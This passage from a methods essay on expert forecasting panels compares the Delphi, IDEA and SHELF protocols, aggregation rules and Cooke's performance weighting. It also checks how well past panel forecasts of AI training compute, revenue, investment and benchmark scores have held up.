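Most organisers skip the first step, and laboratory experiments often leave out the explanations too. This affects how to interpret the results, because a round without explanations gives the experts very little to learn from.

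Suppose five experts answer the planner's question about the largest training run with 29.0, 29.3, 29.5, 29.8 and 31.4, in powers of ten. The median is 29.5, and the answers span 2.4 OOM. After seeing the median, each expert moves halfway towards it, so the new answers are 29.25, 29.4, 29.5, 29.65 and 30.45. The span has halved to 1.2 OOM, but the median is still 29.5. In general, if everyone moves the same fraction of the way to the median, the spread shrinks by that fraction and the median stays the same, so the panel looks more certain although its forecast is no more or less accurate.

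Accuracy improves only if the experts with the larger errors move further than the others. Suppose the expert who said 29.3 knows of a limit on chip deliveries and explains it. The experts at 29.5 and 29.8 find this convincing and change their answers to 29.3, while the other two don't move. The median falls to 29.3. If the limit is real, the forecast has improved, even though the span is still 2.4 OOM. Researchers call this account of Delphi the theory of errors. It depends on the better-informed experts keeping their answers and the others recognising that they should change theirs.

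### Do later rounds improve accuracy?

Rowe and Wright reviewed studies comparing Delphi's final answers with a plain average of individual answers, taken either from the first round or from a separate group. Delphi was better in 12 studies, worse in two and tied in two. If the methods were equally good, the 14 studies without ties would split at least this unevenly, in either direction, about 1.3 percent of the time by chance.

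The tally somewhat overstates the evidence for Delphi. Only five of the 12 studies found that accuracy improved significantly over the rounds, and two of those five may have used the same data. In another five, Delphi was better more often than not, or by an amount too small to be significant. The last two found an improvement only under certain conditions. Marvin Jolson and Gerald Rossow's panels became more accurate on questions in their own fields and less accurate on others. In a study by Frederick Parenté and colleagues, later rounds improved forecasts of *when* an event would occur but not of *whether* it would. By contrast, David Gustafson and colleagues found that Delphi groups were less accurate than their own first-round averages on seven of eight items.

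Adding rounds improves a panel's forecasts only up to a point. In Brockhoff's experiment, accuracy rose until the third round and then fell. Robert Erffmeyer and colleagues found that quality rose until the fourth round and then levelled off. Rowe and Wright suggest that three structured rounds are generally enough, and they advise against adding more to try to force a consensus when experts have good reasons to disagree. Some panel members also drop out with each extra round.

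Panellists' second answers may be better simply because they have thought about the question again. In *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996), Rowe and Wright had groups forecast economic and political events under three conditions. Between rounds, some groups saw the group's averages, some saw other members' reasons without averages, and a control condition had no feedback. Accuracy rose in all three. Most studies in the tally compared only the first and last rounds, so they can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of thinking again. In two experiments that did include a control, feedback either failed to improve accuracy or reduced it, although the feedback was mostly averages without reasons.

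### Reasons against medians

The 1996 experiment is also the main evidence for sending back reasons. Accuracy improved most in the condition with reasons. People who read reasons changed their forecasts less than people in the other two conditions, but their changes tended to be towards the right answer, which was not true of the larger changes in the other conditions. A 1974 study by Roger Best gives some support, since adding reasons to the averages led to more accurate answers than averages alone.

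Sackman complained in *Delphi Critique* that the method produced "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". The experiments largely support this criticism when the feedback is only a median, which shows experts the group's central estimate but gives them no grounds for moving towards it.

The classical rule collects reasons only from experts whose estimates fall outside the quartiles. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend collecting them from everyone, because people who give the same number may have different reasons for it. In the planner's panel, one expert might reach 29.5 by extending the trend and slowing it to account for chip supply, while another might take the figure from a published projection.

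In a larger and more recent test, *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) recruited 252 people online to answer ten yes-or-no questions about the near future. After each answer, participants saw between 6 and 18 answers, each with a reason, from a pool of 30 people questioned earlier, and could then revise their own. Using these earlier answers let the researchers study individuals instead of whole groups. They estimated that comparing live panels of only two sizes, five and nine people, would have taken 840 participants, which helps to explain why there are so few good experiments on Delphi.

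Participants changed at most slightly more than one answer in ten. Changes for the better and worse roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy did not improve. Bolger and colleagues connect this with the familiar finding that people give too little weight to advice compared with their own opinion.

However, the design made improvement unusually difficult. After answering, each participant saw a set of answers in which two-thirds opposed their own, so those who had started with the right answer faced a majority for the wrong one. In a real panel, feedback would more often have favoured the right answer, because most participants were right at the start on eight of the ten questions. If 35 percent of all first answers were wrong, and right and wrong answers had been equally likely to change, there would have been almost twice as many changes for the worse as for the better. A balance between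 the two therefore means that people who were wrong were nearly twice as likely to change their minds as people who were right. This is consistent with the reasons having helped, but the experiment can't confirm it because it had no condition without reasons.

Wright and Rowe (2011), in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, conclude that a change of opinion is most likely to be appropriate when the group is varied, the minority is protected from pressure to conform, and members can judge the reasoning behind the advice. The last condition is the hardest to meet. An economist on the planner's panel, for example, may be unable to tell whether an engineer's claim about chip packaging is sound. Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, therefore look for ways to make panellists evaluate every argument properly. The planner could do this simply by asking each expert, before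 the second answer, which of the listed reasons would change the forecast most if true, and how likely that reason is to be true.

### Discussion with a facilitator

Experts can also discuss the questions, but the evidence is against doing so in an ordinary meeting, where the most senior or most talkative person can dominate. Rowe and Wright count five studies in which Delphi groups were more accurate than such meetings, one in which they were less accurate and two ties. The nominal group technique, in which experts answer privately before and after a discussion, has done better against Delphi. Of six comparisons, two favoured it, one favoured Delphi and three found no notable difference.

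Discussion has one possible advantage that averaging lacks, which is that it can correct a mistake most of the group has made. In Janet Sniezek's *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* (1989), existing work groups forecast sales by four methods, one of them Delphi. All four gave better forecasts than an average of the members' first estimates, which shared a bias. (Rowe and Wright's tally already includes this study, so it is not additional evidence.)

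The IDEA protocol, whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, is a recent arrangement of this kind:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question alone and privately gives a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate. In the four-step version, the expert also states how likely the true value is to fall between the bounds.
2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows the answers without names. The experts compare evidence, and settle what the question means.
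3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately answers again.
4. **Aggregate.** The organiser combines the second answers mathematically.

The experts do not have to agree. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used the protocol to rank emerging issues. It kept scores anonymous in both rounds and sought a shared understanding of terms, but not consensus on the issues.

If experts choose their own level of confidence, the organiser has to rescale their bounds before combining them. Suppose one of the planner's experts gives a range of 29.0 to 30.8 with a best estimate of 30.2, and is 60 percent sure of the range. To turn this into an 80 percent range, the organiser usually stretches each side by 80/60. The lower bound moves from 1.2 to 1.6 below the best estimate and the upper from 0.6 to 0.8 above it, giving 28.6 to 31.0. This is a rule of thumb, and the expert should see the result and be free to correct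 it.

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the method on real forecasts. They randomly divided 76 people with varying expertise into eight groups, which estimated 14 future physical and biological quantities on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than individuals' estimates. The discussion round improved both the pooled and individual estimates, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, five groups of five people judged whether 25 findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies, and classified 84 percent of them correctly.

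Neither study shows that discussion caused these good results, because neither had a group that answered twice without talking. Such a group might also have improved, as Rowe and Wright's control group did. People who helped develop the protocol also ran most of the tests.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), developed by Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, goes further by aiming for agreement. The facilitator first gives the experts a dossier of the evidence. Each expert privately writes down a plausible range, a median and quartiles. The facilitator fits a probability curve to each expert's answers and shows the group all the curves. After discussing the differences, the experts agree on a single curve for what a rational, impartial observer who had heard the whole discussion would believe, which may differ from their own opinions.

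The observer is clever because it lets an expert concede that others have a case without giving up a position. But the final curve depends on a discussion, and on a facilitator who can keep the loudest expert from dominating it. Few studies have tested the results. In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation Using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2021), Cameron Williams, Kevin Wilson and Nina Wilson compared ways of combining experts' forecasts for one clinical trial. SHELF's curves scored best, but one panel is not enough to settle whether SHELF is better in general. SHELF also takes a lot of time per question, so it suits a planner who needs forecasts of two or three crucial quantities better than one who needs thirty.

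Whatever the protocol, experts must be able to give a second answer easily. The OECD project held three-hour online meetings after its surveys and invited the experts to go back and change their ratings. Baret and colleagues report that none did, although several had said during the meeting how they would change their answers. The organisers therefore had only first-round ratings, which partly conflicted with the discussion. An organiser should open the answer form before the meeting ends and leave ten minutes for experts to fill it in.

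### Sixty experts and the most disputed items

The UK Government Office for Science used a Delphi to decide which items were worth discussing. Its *Drivers of technological needs project* (2024) aimed to find which technologies matter most to four national goals, for the environment, health, security and the digital economy. The project recruited 60 experts from government, business and universities, about 15 for each goal.

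In a first survey, the experts listed the technical capabilities that each goal required, such as delivering effective health services in people's homes. The project team merged similar suggestions into a list of 10 to 20 capabilities for each goal and sent the lists back for review. In a second survey, the experts anonymously scored each capability from 1 (not directly relevant) to 5 (essential), and the team calculated the mean and standard deviation. In a workshop for each goal, the experts then discussed and rescored the ten capabilities whose scores varied most. The final list had 68 capabilities and included charts of the scores before and after the workshops.

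This procedure saves the experts' time for items where somebody may know something the others don't, since an hour of discussion would add little on an item where 15 people independently agree. The procedure would suit the planner well, with one adjustment. All of GO-Science's items shared a five-point scale, whereas 0.3 OOM of training compute and 10 percentage points of working hours have no common unit. The planner could divide each question's spread by the smallest difference that would change a decision, and discuss the questions with the highest ratios.

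The before-and-after charts may overstate the effect of discussion, though, because the spread of scores on the most disputed items will tend to narrow at the next scoring even if nobody learns anything. For example, an expert who hurried through the survey and marked a 1 instead of a 4 would have widened the spread, helped to put the item on the agenda and then corrected the mistake at the workshop. To measure the effect of discussion separately, an organiser could have the experts rescore a random half of the disputed items before discussing them. There are also no true values to check the scores against, so the workshops could show agreement but not accuracy.

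### A disagreement that discussion did not resolve

The Forecasting Research Institute tested discussion over a much longer period in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 people who were sceptical of the risk from AI and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The participants read, wrote and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

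The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse without recovery, by 2100. The groups' median forecasts were:

| | Sceptics | Concerned | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.10% | 25% | 24.9 | 250 |
| After | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | 167 |

The gap shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its forecast. It is doubtful how much of this change came from the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

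Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments does not explain the remaining gap. Differences in their forecasts for the next few years also explain little of it. The participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would bring the groups closer together. Learning the answer to one of the best, about whether evaluators would find certain autonomous abilities in AI systems, would close only about 5 percent of the gap on average. The two groups began with different views of the world. The sceptics assumed that large changes usually come slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned participants started from what has happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived.

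The discussion did show where the groups agreed. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30 percent, and the concerned group 40 percent, to extinction or another severe harm, such as a large fall in population or wellbeing, within the next thousand years. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon such harm might happen and how likely extinction was in particular.

The OECD's experts, by contrast, often said they would change their ratings once the meeting had helped them understand the task better. Misunderstandings and missing facts are fairly easy to correct, and they probably play a larger part in disagreements about a driver a few years ahead than in disagreements about extinction. When a gap survives a good discussion, an organiser should publish both views rather than an average. The arithmetic mean of 0.12 percent and 20 percent is 10 percent and the geometric mean is 1.5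 percent, and neither matches the typical view in either group.

### Mean, median and the mean of logarithms

If the answers form a single group, the organiser still has to choose how to combine them. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* distinguishes behavioural combination, in which the group works towards a shared answer (as in SHELF), from mathematical combination, which uses a formula. In forecasts of compute, the choice of formula can matter more than the discussion.

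The table shows the results of applying four rules to the planner's five first-round answers of 29.0, 29.3, 29.5, 29.8 and 31.4. The last column shows the results if the highest answer is 32.4 instead.

| Rule | Result | In FLOP | With 32.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the FLOP figures | 30.7 | 5 × 10³⁰ | 31.7 |
| Mean of the logarithms | 29.8 | 6 × 10²⁹ | 30.0 |
| Mean of the logarithms without the highest and lowest answers | 29.5 | 3 × 10²⁹ | 29.5 |
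| Median | 29.5 | 3 × 10²⁹ | 29.5 |

The mean of the FLOP figures is almost 17 times the median and higher than four of the five forecasts. The highest forecast makes up 95 percent of the total. Using the mean is defensible if the planner believes that each expert is equally likely to be right and that costs rise in proportion to compute, because a small chance of an enormous run then deserves a lot of weight. But because the result depends so heavily on one expert's answer, it would be better to ask the whole panel for a 90th or 95th percentile.

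Averaging the logarithms gives a tenfold difference the same influence whichever expert it comes from. This is the natural rule if the planner measures error as a ratio, though one extreme answer can still shift the result, here by a factor of two. The median ignores how extreme the highest answer is, but it is usually less stable than an average. Dropping the highest and lowest answers and averaging the rest (a trimmed mean) is a reasonable compromise. Rowe and Wright recommend either this or the median when there are extreme values.

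Ranges need a separate rule. Suppose one expert gives an 80 percent range of 28.5 to 29.5, and another gives 30.0 to 31.0. Averaging the ends gives 29.25 to 30.25, which is as narrow as each expert's range and excludes both central estimates. If the organiser instead averages the probabilities the experts give to each value, the combined 80 percent range is about 28.7 to 30.8, assuming bell curves. The second method treats the disagreement as uncertainty, which is usually what a planner wants. The extra width also helps if the experts tend to make their ranges too narrow, as most people do.

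### Cooke's classical model

All these rules give the experts equal weight. It would be better to give more weight to the better forecasters, if the organiser knew who they were. Asking the experts to rate their own expertise doesn't help much. Rowe and Wright found some studies in which self-rated expertise was associated with accuracy and several in which it was not. In an experiment by Jean-Claude Larréché and Reza Moinpour, using only the answers of the most expert members improved accuracy when they were chosen by an outside measure, but not when they were chosen by their own confidence.

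Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology devised the best-known outside measure, the classical model. Before the real questions, each expert answers seed questions of the kind that Kallen and Cooke used, giving a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each. These percentiles divide the possible values into four bands, and the true value should fall into them with probabilities *p* of 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent. For a well-calibrated expert answering 20 seed questions, the four bands should contain about 1, 9, 9 and 1 true values.

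The calibration score measures how far the expert's actual shares *s* are from this:

*D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)*

*calibration = probability that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2ND*

Here *N* is the number of seed questions. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It is close to 1 if the true values fall within the expert's stated ranges about as often as the expert's probabilities imply, and close to 0 if they often fall outside those ranges.

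Calibration alone would reward experts who give enormous ranges, so the information score measures how concentrated each answer is. The organiser takes a background range slightly wider than all the experts' answers and works out the share *r* of that range in each of the expert's four bands:

*information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)*

Suppose the background range is 27 to 32 in powers of ten. Expert A answers 29, 30 and 31, and expert B answers 29.5, 30 and 30.5. A's bands cover 40, 20, 20 and 20 percent of the background range, for an information score of 0.56. B's cover 50, 10, 10 and 30 percent, for a score of 1.15. The model averages each expert's scores over all the seed questions, and this example assumes that each average equals the score given here. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, but it is zero if calibration falls below a cutoff that the organiser or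 the model sets.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four bands | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 3, 7, 7, 3 |
| Calibration | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Information | 0.56 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Weight | 82% | 18% |

B's answers were twice as informative, but six of the 20 true values fell outside B's ranges when only two should have. Calibration differs between experts by much larger factors than information does, so the weights depend mostly on calibration.

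The example also shows how fragile the weights are. Suppose two of B's six surprises had fallen just inside the range instead of just outside it, so that the 20 outcomes split 2, 8, 8 and 2. B's calibration would rise from 0.10 to 0.62 and B's weight from 18 to 57 percent, making B the more influential expert.

### Does performance weighting work?

Any weighting scheme looks good on the questions used to set the weights, so the fair test is to set the weights on some seed questions and score the result on the others. Abigail Colson and Cooke did this for 33 professional studies in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), using 80 percent of the seed questions to set the weights. On the remaining questions, performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, where the score is the product of calibration and information. If the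 two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least this favourable to performance weights would be about 0.001.

The combined forecasts with performance weights were about twice as informative as those with equal weights, but their calibration score was only about three-quarters as high. Performance weighting scored higher overall because its ranges were much narrower and its calibration was only modestly worse. That trade-off may suit someone choosing between two options, but a planner who must not run short of electricity may prefer the wider, better-calibrated range. The test also provides little information about how close the central estimates were to the truth, which many users of a forecast look at first.

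Robert Clemen had been more sceptical in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (2008). He removed one seed question at a time, set the weights using the rest and tested them on the missing question. He found no clear advantage for performance weights. Defenders of the model reply that his test is biased against it, because removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight, and the weights are then tested on that same question. The objection is sound, and Colson and Cooke's larger sets of held-out questions reduce the problem. But their seed and test questions still come from the same study, so their test cannot show that an expert who does well on seed questions will also do well on the real ones.

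Baret and colleagues note that valid weights are hard to obtain in practice and that testing may alienate the experts. Writing the seed questions can also leave fewer experts for the panel. In *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model*, a study of how an oyster parasite spreads, two international specialists helped write 15 seed questions and so could not join the panel of 18 who answered them.

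### Seed questions about drivers and about effects

A good seed question is close to the real subject, and the experts can't look up the answer while they respond. For AI's drivers, it is not difficult to write 15 or 20. Databases and company reports publish new values every few months, so the planner can ask about figures that will appear before the study ends:

- What will Epoch AI's database give as the power capacity of the largest AI data centre three months from today?
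- How much will a named cloud company report in capital spending for the current quarter?
- By what factor will the lowest price for a fixed score on a named benchmark have changed by the end of the quarter?

The answers arrive in time to set the weights, and the questions use the same units as the real ones and require much the same knowledge. But they test knowledge of the next few months. An expert who follows every announcement may score very well without having any special insight into whether growth will slow in 2028. Adding questions about longer periods in the past, such as how much a little-known hardware series changed over five years, would help a little, as long as the experts don't remember the answers.

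Good seed questions are even harder to write for distant effects. No AI system has ever caused the world economy to grow by 15 percent in a year, so there are no similar past cases to ask about. An organiser could ask about the economic effects of electricity or computers, but those questions would test knowledge of economic history. They could ask about next year's growth, but nearly all of that comes from causes unrelated to AI. Weights based on either set would look precise but have no known connection to skill at the real question, so equal weights are the more honest choice.

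### What to do with a small panel and a large one

With 5 to 20 experts, the evidence favours private answers, then a discussion, then private answers again. The steps for the planner would be:

1. Collect a range, a central estimate and a short reason from every expert before anyone sees another answer.
2. Return all the answers and all the reasons without names.
3. Hold one facilitated meeting of at most about ten people, or two parallel meetings for a panel of 20, on the questions with the widest spread. Begin with what each question means.
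4. Have the experts answer again, privately, before they leave the meeting.
5. Hold a third round only if the answers moved a lot in the second and new evidence moved them.
6. Combine the central estimates with the median or a trimmed mean of the logarithms, and the ranges by averaging probabilities. Count the experts equally unless they have answered at least 15 to 20 relevant seed questions, and even then publish the equally weighted result too.
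7. Publish the first-round median and spread next to the final ones.

The last step takes no extra work and lets readers see how much of the agreement came from the exchange. It also lets researchers compare both rounds with the outcome, which would add to the few real tests of whether a second round improves forecasts of drivers.

A panel of several hundred can't hold a useful meeting, and nobody will read several hundred reasons. One private round by online survey, with answers weighted equally and combined by taking the median, gets most of the benefit from a panel this size. If there is money for a second round, the organiser can limit it to the few most disputed questions and show each expert perhaps six reasons. These should be chosen from across the range of answers, so that a minority view appears even if only one person in twenty holds it.

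Someone has to choose and condense those reasons, and Speed and Metwally (2025) point out in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* that the facilitator's framing affects what the panel sees. They had a language model prepare the evidence for panels of six experts on athletic training, and a human facilitator checked its material. They also recorded conditional agreement as a separate category, for experts whose ratings differed but whose reasons showed that they would agree if the circumstances were specified. That category would be useful for drivers, since two experts who forecast 29.3 and 30.3 may both expect the lower figure if chip supply is tight and the higher one if it isn't. The model reproduced 95 percent of the conclusions of six published expert panels, but this is weak evidence that it can replace experts. The organisers limited it to sources from before each panel, but its training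 data may have included the panels' conclusions, and those conclusions could be wrong.

With a large panel, the organiser can also make a comparison that most Delphi studies lack, by randomly dividing the experts into three groups for the second round. One group sees reasons, one sees only the median, and one sees nothing new. If all three groups turn out to have improved equally once the outcome is known, the organiser of the next panel can skip feedback and just ask the experts to reconsider their forecasts.

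## How panel forecasts of compute, data and deployment have turned out

Most panel forecasts of AI's drivers are for 2030 or later, so researchers can check only a few so far. In those few, forecasters usually underestimated AI spending, training compute and revenue, often by a factor of two or more. They also underestimated many of AI's test scores, and the record is too short to show whether they forecast the drivers or the test scores better.

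The ratio of the outcome to the forecast shows how large an error was, but it can't compare an error in dollars with an error in test scores. A better measure for that comparison is the probability the forecasters gave to an outcome at least as extreme as the real one. If outcomes they gave less than a 5 percent chance keep happening, their ranges were too narrow or in the wrong place.

### Training costs and hardware prices

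In 2022 the XPT's superforecasters gave a median forecast of $35 million for the compute cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, and the experts' median was $60 million. A similar Metaculus question, *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, has a result of $178 million, apparently for 2024 or an earlier year. That is five times the superforecasters' median and three times the experts'. The typical superforecaster gave only a 5 percent chance to a cost above $70 million. If the cost grew at a steady rate from the superforecasters' median for 2024 to their median for 2050, it would not reach $178 million until about 2044.

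The real error may be larger, because the XPT's question also counted models their developers never released. Hadshar reports that Cotra thought the most expensive of these were likely to cost two to eight times as much as the published ones.

The superforecasters also underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy. According to Hadshar, Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was outside their 90 percent range for 2024. Their median forecasts for cost and price together imply that the largest training run at the end of 2024 would use about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Extrapolating back from Grok 4, assuming growth of 5× a year, gives about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, eight times as much. The gap is this large because the forecasts of spending and of computation per dollar were both too low, and the two errors multiply.

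Secrecy explains part of this, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 but did not announce it until March 2023, five months after the XPT closed. Discussion may also have made the forecasts worse, because the experts reportedly began with much higher spending forecasts for 2030 than the superforecasters and then lowered them. Even at the top of the experts' final range for growth, spending would rise from $60 million in 2024 to only about $175 million in 2030, roughly what the largest training run had already cost by 2024.

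The XPT's third driver question, on the efficiency of training image classifiers, is harder to score. During the tournament, one team noticed that nobody had submitted new results to the public page for the OpenAI series on which the question was based. Erdil and Besiroglu's later estimate suggests that the superforecasters' forecast was too low, but that estimate used a different measure from the one in the question.

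### The largest training run

Metaculus has asked directly about training compute since January 2021. Its question *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* has published results for three dates. A petaFLOPS-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the work done in a day by a computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. On the earliest date, the largest run had used 13,500 petaFLOPS-days, or 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The crowd's median forecast was 17,000, about 26 percent too high, and the result fell between its quartiles of 7,700 and 37,300.

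The next two results on Metaculus were 31,700 and 321,000, so the record rose about tenfold between the two dates. Metaculus published another set of forecasts in early 2023, just before most forecasters could have known about this jump. They covered 30 indicators from Our World in Data, at intervals from one to 100 years. The site's public community and a small group of professionals, drawn from the most accurate 2 percent of its forecasters, made their forecasts separately. The table shows both groups' reported medians for the largest training run, next to estimates of what happened.

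| | By 2023 | By 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional forecasters | 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Public community | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Largest known run | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The professionals' forecast was too low by a factor of eight for 2023 and 17 for 2025. Measured in orders of magnitude, about 70 percent of the 2025 error was already present in the 2023 forecast, and the rest came from expecting growth of only 2.1× a year between the two dates. The public's forecasts were about twice as high and therefore closer, despite the professionals' strong general record.

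Forecasters have overestimated some kinds of compute. The same professionals reportedly expected the fastest supercomputer of 2025 to perform 4.1 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, but the actual record was 1.8 × 10¹⁸. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, similarly found that progress was slower than forecasters expected on the compute questions in a tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. These questions covered the performance of graphics chips per dollar and the total capacity of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers.

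On chip prices, the Metaculus forecasters expected too much improvement, whereas the XPT's superforecasters expected too little. Differences in dates, chips and number formats could explain the difference, since a chip can perform many more operations a second when each one uses fewer digits. The explanation for supercomputers is simpler. Governments and laboratories buy most of these machines for scientific simulations, and some of the fastest have no graphics chips, as Prieto points out. An AI investment boom therefore increases their total capacity much less than it increases the computing power used for the largest training run.

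### Training data

I found no comparable record of panel forecasts for training data. None of the XPT's driver questions covered it, nor did the Metaculus tournament that Prieto analysed or Foretell's 16 resolved questions. Some other panel may have forecast the size of training sets or the exhaustion of human-written text, but either forecast would be difficult to score.

Forecasts of training set size are hard to check, mostly because developers of leading models seldom publish token counts. The largest published training set may be much smaller than the largest in use. Forecasts of when developers will run out of good text also have the problem that no measurement marks the date. The shortage sets in gradually, because a developer running short can repeat passages, accept worse text, buy private archives or generate more text with a model.

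A forecast of when training will exhaust the stock of public text depends on how much text exists. Epoch AI's range for that stock spans a factor of ten. Training sets growing 2.7× a year would take 2.3 years to grow that much, so uncertainty about the stock alone moves the date of exhaustion by more than two years. An organiser could avoid the problem by asking about a fixed threshold, for example when a developer will first report training a model on 10¹⁴ distinct tokens of text.

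Beliefs about data affected other forecasts. Hadshar collected arguments for low spending, including one from some XPT participants that language models would run short of data, which would keep the models small and reduce the compute they needed. The largest runs have since grown by about 5× a year, so the prediction about compute was wrong for these years. The participants may still have been right about the data shortage, because developers can use additional compute to train for longer on the same text or to have models practise on problems with checkable answers.

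### Investment, revenue and use

The deployment forecast that was most clearly wrong came from an unusually optimistic group. Epoch AI analysed a survey, run by the website AI Digest, in which 421 people forecast AI's progress during 2025. AI Digest recruited most of them through social media and its newsletter. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though seldom more than five years. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

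The survey's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the outcome was $30.4 billion. The survey had given a starting value of $4.7 billion, but its OpenAI figure was from August 2024. By December 2024 the total was about $6.4 billion.

The effect of the outdated figure can be separated from the error about growth:

*30.4 ÷ 16 = (6.4 ÷ 4.7) × (4.75 ÷ 3.4)*

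The left side is the total error, a factor of 1.9. The first factor on the right, 1.36, is the error in the starting value. The second, 1.4, is the actual growth of 4.75× divided by the 3.4× growth needed to get from $4.7 billion to $16 billion. If the forecasters multiplied the number they were given by the growth they expected, the old data caused about half of the error. Epoch AI puts more emphasis on growth, because many written explanations mentioned rates of only 2–3× a year. Under either explanation, revenue grew faster than even these forecasters expected.

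LEAP's 2025 forecast of global private investment in AI, a median of $260 billion in 2030, also looks too low. Stanford University's AI Index, which supplies the data for the series LEAP used, reportedly shows growth of 127.5 percent in 2025. That would take the series from about $130 billion to about $295 billion, or slightly less after inflation, so investment would have passed the 2030 median in the same year the panel gave it. A collapse in investment could still bring the 2030 figure down to $260 billion, and an expert who expected a boom followed by a crash would have been right to give a low number. A question about peak investment would have distinguished this expert from one who expected slow growth throughout.

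LEAP's other deployment forecasts are less informative so far. The forecasts of AI's electricity use and of AI-assisted work hours described earlier are for 2030. The panel also forecast AI-assisted work hours for the end of 2025, but that question's misleading baseline would make any error hard to interpret. The earliest forecast of data-centre capacity is for 2026.

### Whether drivers are easier to forecast than capabilities

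The XPT's forecasts of AI's abilities were also too low. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, superforecasters gave language models' actual results a probability of 9.3 percent on MATH (competition mathematics), 7.2 percent on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and 20.1 percent on QuALITY (reading long texts). They gave a 2.3 percent chance to AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, the month in which this happened. Their average probability for the four outcomes was 9.7 percent.

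On the same scale, they did no better at forecasting drivers. They had assigned a probability below 5 percent to the actual training cost, and likewise to the actual hardware price. The XPT therefore does not support the idea that measurable inputs are easier to forecast than AI capabilities, though this evidence comes from only two driver questions, both about the same investment boom.

In the AI Digest survey, the same people forecast five benchmarks and revenue over the same year, which allows another comparison. The last column divides the expected change by the actual change, so 100 percent is a perfect forecast.

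| Quantity | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of the change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
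| Revenue of three AI developers | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 44% |

Revenue has the worst result, but if the change is measured on a logarithmic scale, as suits a forecaster who thinks in growth rates, its share is 66 percent, between those for Cybench and OSWorld. Newer scores also helped some of the benchmark forecasts. OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best scores to 24 percent on FrontierMath and 71.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified around the time of the survey, but the organisers added these figures only after some respondents had answered from the old ones.

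A LEAP forecast from late 2025 proved wrong much sooner. The median expert expected the best model to score 14 percent on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

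The small number of problems makes this a noisy test. A comment below the institute's article points out that the set had only 15, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each, although between them they had solved three different problems. A model with a 14 percent chance of solving each problem would solve at least five of 15 about 5 percent of the time. But the record is the best result from many models, and if ten such models had independent results, there would be a 39 percent chance that at least one solved five or more. The forecast was probably too low, but a benchmark with several hundred problems would have been a more reliable test.

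Prieto's analysis has the most questions of both kinds. By June 2023, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had a clear answer. They covered benchmarks, compute, economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies, and the number of new papers in areas of machine learning. For each question, Prieto looked at where the outcome fell in the crowd's probability distribution. If the crowd was unbiased, outcomes should be spread evenly across the percentiles.

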